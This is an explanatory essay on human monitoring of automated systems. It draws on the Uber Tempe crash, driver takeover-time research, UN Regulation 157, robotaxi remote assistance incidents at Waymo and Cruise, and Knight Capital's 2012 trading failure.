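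Green's demand for evidence is the hardest to meet, because few organisations measure how well their human monitors perform. The supplier-payment company can easily show a regulator that a reviewer opened every invoice. To show that the reviewer provides control, it would need to report how many planted fraudulent invoices the reviewer caught at a normal working pace and after weeks in which nothing went wrong.

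## Drivers asked to take back control of a car

A driver who supervises an automated car often has only two or three seconds to catch a mistake, while a reviewer of supplier payments may have minutes. Psychologists have timed drivers taking back control in well over a hundred experiments, and accident investigators can reconstruct failed takeovers from the cars' recordings.

### Monitors and fallback operators

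SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. They differ in what they leave to the person behind the wheel.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly and steps in unprompted |
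| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and stops safely if it has to | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

The driver is a monitor at level 2 and a fallback operator at level 3. The two roles are easy to confuse because a good level 2 system can drive for an hour without needing help. Ford's BlueCruise is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. Test cars can also cause confusion, because a safety driver must act as a monitor until the software is reliable, even if the company is developing a level 4 car.

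One safety driver held both roles on the same evening, responding to an alert and later having to notice danger herself. On 18 March 2018, she was in an Uber test car that was driving itself around Tempe, Arizona, when an alert told her that the automation was switching off. She took control three seconds later and turned the automation back on ten seconds after that. The US National Transportation Safety Board found this exchange in the car's records while investigating a crash about 19 minutes later, in which the same car killed a pedestrian. This time the driver was supposed to notice the danger herself, and no alert came until a fifth of a second before the impact.

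### The last six seconds in Tempe

The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk (KPBS, 2019). It was about ten at night, and the street lights were on. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the automation did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 km/h | | Looked down towards her phone |
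| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Reclassified her as "other" and assumed she was not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Reclassified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Looking down |
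| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Switched off when the driver steered | Steered left |

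She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car had detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict where she was going. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Objects classified as "other" had no expected destination, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

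Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The software waited when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. The car gave no alert when the wait began. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

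Uber had thus left the driver to handle the emergencies that its software could not, which is the pattern Bainbridge described in industrial plants. It had also removed a protection that did not depend on her. The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber switched this off whenever the automation was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulated versions of her movements and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

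An attentive driver would have needed more time than the automatic brake, but would probably have had enough. The driver had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. The NTSB says that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculates that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and start braking, and concludes that they would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The actual driver looked up about one second before impact.

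### How Uber set up the driver's job

The driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous circuit. She told investigators that she had been dealing with the car's tablet computer just before the crash, but its records contained no sign of this.

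She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Laboratory studies of vigilance would predict lapses of attention in such a job, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its rule against phone use. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anybody had checked hers.

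Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's cars had carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and take notes on anything unusual. Uber then introduced a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a safeguard and given the driver more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

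Skitka's experiments with pairs of students suggest that adding a second person to monitor doesn't automatically catch more mistakes. In Uber's cars, however, a second person could have seen the driver's phone. That colleague may do more good by keeping the driver attentive than by spotting pedestrians.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds and informed a supervisor. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped holding back its own braking in emergencies. According to Fortune, Uber also told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. If Uber's own estimate is right, better software would have made the driver's reaction irrelevant in this case.

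### The moral crumple zone

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A grand jury charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

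Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this kind of result a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person nearest to a failed automated system with the part of a car that is designed to crush in a collision to protect the people inside. That person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the reactor operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

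Vasquez fits this description only in part, because she had more control than the term implies. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view, at least three weeks of training and, by the NTSB's estimate, enough time to react. Of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, she most clearly lacked self-control, because she was not paying attention. People disagree about how far that was her own doing. She chose to play a television show for the whole trip, and a safety driver who does that deserves some blame. But the NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber already knew that some of its drivers used their phones. A company that puts hundreds of people in this role can expect a few of them to stop watching.

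Vasquez also had no say in the decisions that left the car depending on her alone. Uber chose to remove her colleague, switch off the car's factory-installed automatic braking, delay the braking of its own system and leave the recordings unwatched. She was at fault, but she was the only person prosecutors charged, so she also took the blame for failures that were not hers.

The alert is a purer example of what Elish describes. It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond. If Vasquez had been entering a note on the tablet, as her job sometimes required, she could have been just as late without being at fault. The log would still have shown that the car alerted her and she failed to prevent the crash.

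Courts can divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, reached for a dropped phone and drove into a parked car, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. He admitted his mistake, and he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami nevertheless decided that Tesla shared responsibility for how people used its system. It held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

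### Takeover times in the laboratory

Most experiments on takeovers test fallback operators. The car sounds an alert or a hazard appears, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The mean of the average takeover times from 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds.

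The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds. People who had to brake for an obvious red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation of the averages across conditions was 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers also differed within each condition, and they tended to differ more where the average was longer.

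Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies to find out what makes people faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Looking at something else, with free hands | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
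| Receiving a request instead of only seeing the hazard | 0.58 s faster |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 s faster |

The last figure rests on five or fewer studies. Mental effort alone seems to matter less than tasks that occupy the eyes and hands. *When Context Dominates* (2026) likewise found that neither conversation nor a memory task significantly changed how long drivers took to carry out a takeover.

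Drivers with a larger time budget take over more slowly because they use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. A slow takeover therefore does not always mean that the driver could not have taken over faster. A fast takeover can also be bad, such as when a startled driver brakes too hard or swerves.

The average of 2.72 seconds may also be too optimistic. Most studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people were about a second faster the second time. The averages also left out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, which might instead have made people slower, since they had no real crash to fear. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show how much time is safe, because the slowest drivers cause the accidents.

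Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitor the automation until the car signalled them to take over, with no hazard ahead. Individual takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and drivers were slower and more variable when they had been reading. The University of Southampton's press release about the study, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), advises designers to consider this range as well as the average.

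Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reviews an experiment that shows why. Drivers had ten seconds' warning, and their average takeover time was almost the same in two conditions (5.86 and 5.87 seconds), but the standard deviations were 1.57 and 4.01 seconds. If the times followed a lognormal distribution (most of them short, with a long tail of slow ones), about 1.5% of drivers would need more than ten seconds in the first condition and about 12% in the second, a difference in safety that the averages don't show.

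### From touching the wheel to driving steadily

These experiments measure the time until the driver first does something, which may be well before they are driving normally. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens next, using data from 37 drivers in a motorway simulator at the University of Leeds. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. On both drives, it switched off without first asking the driver to take over.

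The drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then suddenly many, and their position in the lane became more variable. Both measures settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers steered better when the automation switched off on schedule, probably because they expected it. When it switched off because they were looking away, their eyes kept wandering for up to 40 seconds.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres every second.

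| Time | What it measures | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s | Fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' review | 25 m |
| 2.7 s | Mean of all the averages in the review | 98 m |
| 19.8 s | Slowest average in the review | 715 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 928 m |
| 35 s | Steering begins to settle in Merat and colleagues' experiment | 1.3 km |

The longer distances are harmless if the automation can keep driving in the meantime, as it could in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but dangerous if it has already stopped, as in the Leeds simulator. The 35 seconds that Merat and colleagues measured there is how long drivers took to steer steadily, and a driver can brake for an obstacle long before that. But a driver who has just taken over may not be ready for a second surprise a kilometre down the road.

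### Takeovers on real roads

Level 2 drivers usually take over without a request, so there is no alert from which to time their response. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected video and vehicle data from the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. They gathered 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another car, leaving out takeovers for planned manoeuvres such as turns.

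In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was catching up with the one in front. They used time to collision, the time until the cars would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

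The finding shows that the danger often peaks after the person has formal control, but not that the takeovers caused it. The gap was already closing, and braking takes time to reverse that, so the margin might have shrunk just as much if the automation had stayed on. A log that records only who was in control at the worst moment would make the driver look responsible for a situation that developed under the automation.

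The recordings also contain only the takeovers that happened, so they cannot show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't, which is the kind of failure that killed Herzberg. In January 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, stepped up an investigation of BlueCruise after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles. The agency noted that at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above, the system was designed not to respond to distant stationary objects, to avoid false alarms. Uber had held back braking for the same reason. In both cases, the driver has to react where the system is designed not to, usually after a long period in which the car needed no help.

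Carmakers increasingly use cameras to check that drivers are watching. Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has had to include a system that warns distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, it must warn drivers who look away, for example down at a phone, for longer than about 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that the driver had to start braking about two seconds before impact. A simple calculation from the car's stopping distance of about 21 metres gives a later limit of about 1.1 seconds. The warning would have left the driver between half a second and 1.4 seconds to react, which might just have been enough. It would also have gone off during the 26.5-second look on the previous circuit, when there was still time to change the driver's behaviour.

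A warning of this kind is safer than switching the automation off, which hands the car to a driver who has just shown they aren't paying attention. Still, the Leeds experiment suggested that the threat of losing the automation can work, since about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road by the third time it switched off. But a camera can only check where drivers look. They can stare at the road without taking in what is happening, just as some of Manzey's participants opened the right readings without taking in what they showed.

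### UN Regulation 157: ask, wait, then stop

At level 3, the driver is allowed to look away, so the car has to be safe while they do. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets safety requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It applies in the EU and Japan, among other places. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, which made them useful mainly in traffic jams. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

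The regulation does not assume that the driver is ready. The car must keep checking for signs such as blinking, movements of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it has not found at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it has to warn the driver, and if that gets no response, it must ask them to take over. When the car needs the driver for any reason, it follows these steps:

1. It issues a request to take over, and makes the request more insistent within four seconds.
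2. It keeps driving while it waits for a response.
3. If the driver has not taken over, it begins to stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and usually brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer away by itself instead of handing control to the driver. If the car can predict that it will have to give up control, for example because the motorway is ending, it must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before that point.

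At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the ten-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops after 19 seconds and about 524 metres. Most drivers in the experiments, though not the slowest, could take over within ten seconds, but few would be steering steadily by then. A late response now leads to a stop instead of a crash. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, but much less so than continuing with nobody in control.

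This satisfies the time condition for human control by giving drivers more time instead of asking them to be faster. It also reduces the driver's contribution to safety, because the car handles sudden emergencies and the driver takes over when there is time. Bainbridge had reached the same conclusion about industrial processes that can fail within seconds.

The sequence still depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so a request with a ten-second wait would have been useless. The Trestle crew had the same weakness whenever the robots missed a problem. Regulation 157 deals with this by requiring the car to drive at least as well as a careful, competent person in the situations it is approved for. A regulator can test many of these situations, but not all that a car might meet.

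### Why carmakers are giving up on level 3

Few people have driven a level 3 car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and from 2025 up to 95 km/h. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, had shelved its level 3 system because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, also because of cost and low demand. General Motors, however, announced in October 2025 that it would start selling a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

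These were commercial decisions and don't show that drivers failed to take over in time. But the requirements that make level 3 safer probably also make it hard to sell. The car's sensors must reach far enough ahead to give the driver ten seconds to take over, and the car must handle any emergency in the meantime and be able to stop without help. Such a car has much of what it needs for level 4, yet its owner still has to stay awake in the driver's seat.

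Level 2 is cheaper to build because the driver has to make up for whatever the car cannot do. Mercedes itself has turned to a more capable level 2 system, which can drive in cities but requires constant supervision. Carmakers are therefore favouring the monitor's role, which people perform badly, over the fallback operator's, which they can perform if the car gives them time. Robotaxi companies have instead removed the driver, and when a car does not have a clear course of action, it sends a request for guidance to a person who may be many kilometres away.

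## Robotaxis that ask a person for advice

The person who gets such a request provides remote assistance, which means sending information or advice while the car's software keeps driving. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven replied, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. The table combines their letters with later answers from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

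| Company | Where remote staff work | Delay each way (milliseconds) | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
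| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad | No, but a tool that has only seen use in training can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

A remote driver has to wait for the video to arrive and then for the car to receive the command. With Waymo's delays, the two waits would total 0.3 seconds from the United States and 0.5 seconds from the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car covers about four metres in 0.3 seconds and seven in 0.5, and the driver's reaction time adds to that distance. Markey's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla avoids most of the problem by keeping the car slow, since at 10 mph it moves only 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

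### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares a request to phoning a friend. Suppose a delivery van is blocking a narrow street:

1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently go on, and it usually finds its own solution before anyone answers.
2. The request goes to a free member of staff who has passed a test for that kind of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle.
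3. The person looks at the scene. They have not been watching this car. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car senses and see what it plans to do. Motional's staff get the view from the outside cameras and a proposed plan.
4. The person answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The software compares the advice with what the sensors now show, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
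6. The person returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo told Markey in its letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

Asking a person for advice is a good use of human judgement. The car notices the problem and acts on the answer, so the person only has to understand the situation and decide. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, the person can take a minute to work out what an odd road closure means. The person's answers can also improve the software. Motional uses paths that people have reviewed to train its software. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now.

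### How many people for how many cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time and just over 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles an hour for each person on duty. About half the staff work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The most experienced group, which deals with collisions and the police, works entirely in the United States.

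By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

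Outsiders cannot check this, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo argued that the raw number means little when the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. That is fair, but Markey also asked what share of requests led a person to change the car's plan, and Waymo kept that figure confidential too.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was more open. It said in November 2023 that its cars asked for help about every four to five miles, and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If Waymo's cars had asked once every five miles in February 2026, they would have sent about 80 requests a minute. Waymo's 70 staff could have kept up only if each request took less than about 53 seconds. Waymo's real rate is probably much lower.

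### When every car asks at once

The basic calculation for staffing is

people busy on average = requests per minute × minutes per answer

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road, each car asks for help once every 20 minutes, and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. The cars send 40 requests a minute, enough to keep 20 people busy. The company needs more than 20 people because requests come in bursts. A standard formula from telephone engineering, which assumes requests arrive at random, gives an average wait of about 23 seconds with 21 people and about one second with 25.

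The company hires 25 people. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and every car needs help after every five minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 160 requests a minute, and answering them would take at least 80 people. The 25 on duty can answer 50 a minute. Within five minutes, about 350 cars are standing still. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests.

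Once the staff are constantly busy, the average wait W, including the time to answer, is

W = N · s / c − T

where N is the number of cars, s the minutes per answer, c the number of staff, and T the driving time between requests. Here W = 800 × 0.5 / 25 − 5 = 11 minutes. Each car drives for five minutes and then stands for eleven, so about 550 of the 800 are standing at any moment.

By the same formula, doubling the staff to 50 reduces the wait to three minutes, but few companies can find 25 more trained people in the middle of a power cut. Taking cars off the road also shortens the wait, by reducing N, and Zoox told Markey that it offers fewer robotaxis when its staff become too busy. Better software does too, by increasing T. If the cars asked only about once every 16 minutes, the original 25 people could just keep up.

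Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

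The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo manually retrieved the rest. Emergency workers also had to move two cars. Some of the stops were caused by heavy traffic or other drivers rather than dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software generally handled them.

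The trouble came from the person's role. Waymo describes its staff as advisers, but when a car waits at a dark traffic light until someone confirms it may go, that person is acting as an approver, and a late answer blocks the street. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car stopped in the middle of an intersection may be safe for its passengers but can still block a fire engine.

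Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars. Since the power cut, it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars ask less often. Both are sensible, given how many lights the cars crossed successfully, but the second works by giving people fewer decisions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a fix for power cuts is not enough and that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could increase requests while cutting the connections that staff need to answer them.

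### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles did too, and nobody crashed.

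All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. The office also asks whether a slow connection might have given the person an outdated picture. The advice came from a US centre, so the longer delay to the Philippines cannot explain the incident.

The software's ability to reject advice probably protects against some kinds of bad advice better than others. If a person suggests a path through a cyclist, the software can reject it because the sensors detect the cyclist. But if the car asks whether a bus has its signals on, the software presumably can't tell reliably from its sensor data, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. People are most useful in cases like this, where the car lacks the information to check their advice.

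Waymo's software had already had its own problem with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo explained that some cars had stopped for a bus and then set off too early because the software concluded that the cars were in the way. The company had updated all 3,067 affected cars by mid-November 2025. In January the car in Austin did better by stopping to ask for advice, but the answer it got led to a worse result than if it had received none.

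One incident isn't enough to estimate how often staff make mistakes, and Waymo declined to give Markey details of others. Waymo retrains staff who make a mistake before they can return to work, but it also measures staff on how quickly they handle requests.

It is also unclear who was driving during the incident. Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car might count as level 2 while it asks for help, and as level 4 again afterwards. On that view, the adviser briefly becomes a driver. The comparison is imperfect because an adviser, unlike a level 2 driver, may see the scene for only a few seconds. Still, the adviser's "No" determined what the car did next. If the law treated advisers as drivers, they could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for a situation they had barely seen.

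### Collisions that take seconds

Waymo accepts that remote assistance cannot help a car avoid a collision in real time. In January 2026, one of its cars in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

A person may also be too late to stop what a car does after a collision. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

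If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, this took about three and a half seconds. In that time, a remote assistant would have had to see the video, realise that someone was under the car and get the car to stop. The car did not need anyone's permission to pull over, so no one had a chance to refuse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this.

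Waymo told Markey that its cars alert staff to a possible collision within about a tenth of a second, but pull over whether or not anyone confirms it. If the software misjudged a crash as Cruise's did, a person would probably be too late again. The car could instead stay still until somebody has checked the video. This would give the person time, but on a fast road a stationary car could cause another crash.

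### Hazards the car never asks about

Like Trestle's robots, a robotaxi cannot ask for help with a problem it has not detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six incidents in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

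Waymo updated the software, let remote staff do more once a car was in a construction zone, and took steps to identify planned closures in advance. Advance warnings, like the lunchtime rules in Electric Elves, cover only situations that someone has foreseen.

Rivers reports that, despite these measures, eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. The company stopped freeway trips elsewhere too.

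People in or near the car can sometimes respond to a problem instead. Tesla's passengers can call its remote staff, and police officers can deal with a car that is in the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer in Austin who got into a Waymo car after about 30 seconds. With the company's help, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. The whole episode lasted less than three minutes, which is quick for someone unfamiliar with the car but far too slow to prevent a crash.

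A company could also have someone watch the fleet as a whole. This person could not stop the first car from entering a closed lane, but could keep the next six out. Waymo's new alert for power cuts does part of this job by detecting a problem that many cars share. But it counts requests for help, so it would not go off for a hazard that none of the cars had recognised.

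## Knight Capital: people intervening in a system that traded faster than they could understand

Someone who watches a whole system still has to know what to do when it fails. On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, could see that something was wrong and had the authority to act. One of their attempts to fix the problem made it worse. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares, nearly all of them by mistake, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

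The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the morning's events in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### A missed server and a reused flag

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had been building up for years:

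- In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
- From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

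When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers read the flag correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The router turned 212 small orders into about four million trades, at roughly 1,500 a second.

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who read them and knew that the firm had retired Power Peg nine years earlier would have had reason to investigate, and almost an hour and a half to do it before the first bad trade.

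### How the repair spread the fault

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

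The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The new code was an obvious suspect because the trouble had started on its first day of use. The team removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, up to eight times as many would have triggered the fault.

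Reverting a bad update is often sensible, but at Knight it restored the old software while orders still carried the flag, which none had done before the update. The team was nearly right to blame the update, but the problem was that one of the eight servers didn't have it. Comparing the servers would have revealed this, though it would also have taken time.

The staff most clearly lacked two of the five conditions of control, information and time. They had the authority to change the software and probably the general skill, though few may have remembered how Power Peg worked. They also had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, they kept trying to understand the system when they needed to stop it first.

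### The cost of a minute's diagnosis

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute.

| Time until the router stops | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $10.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million |
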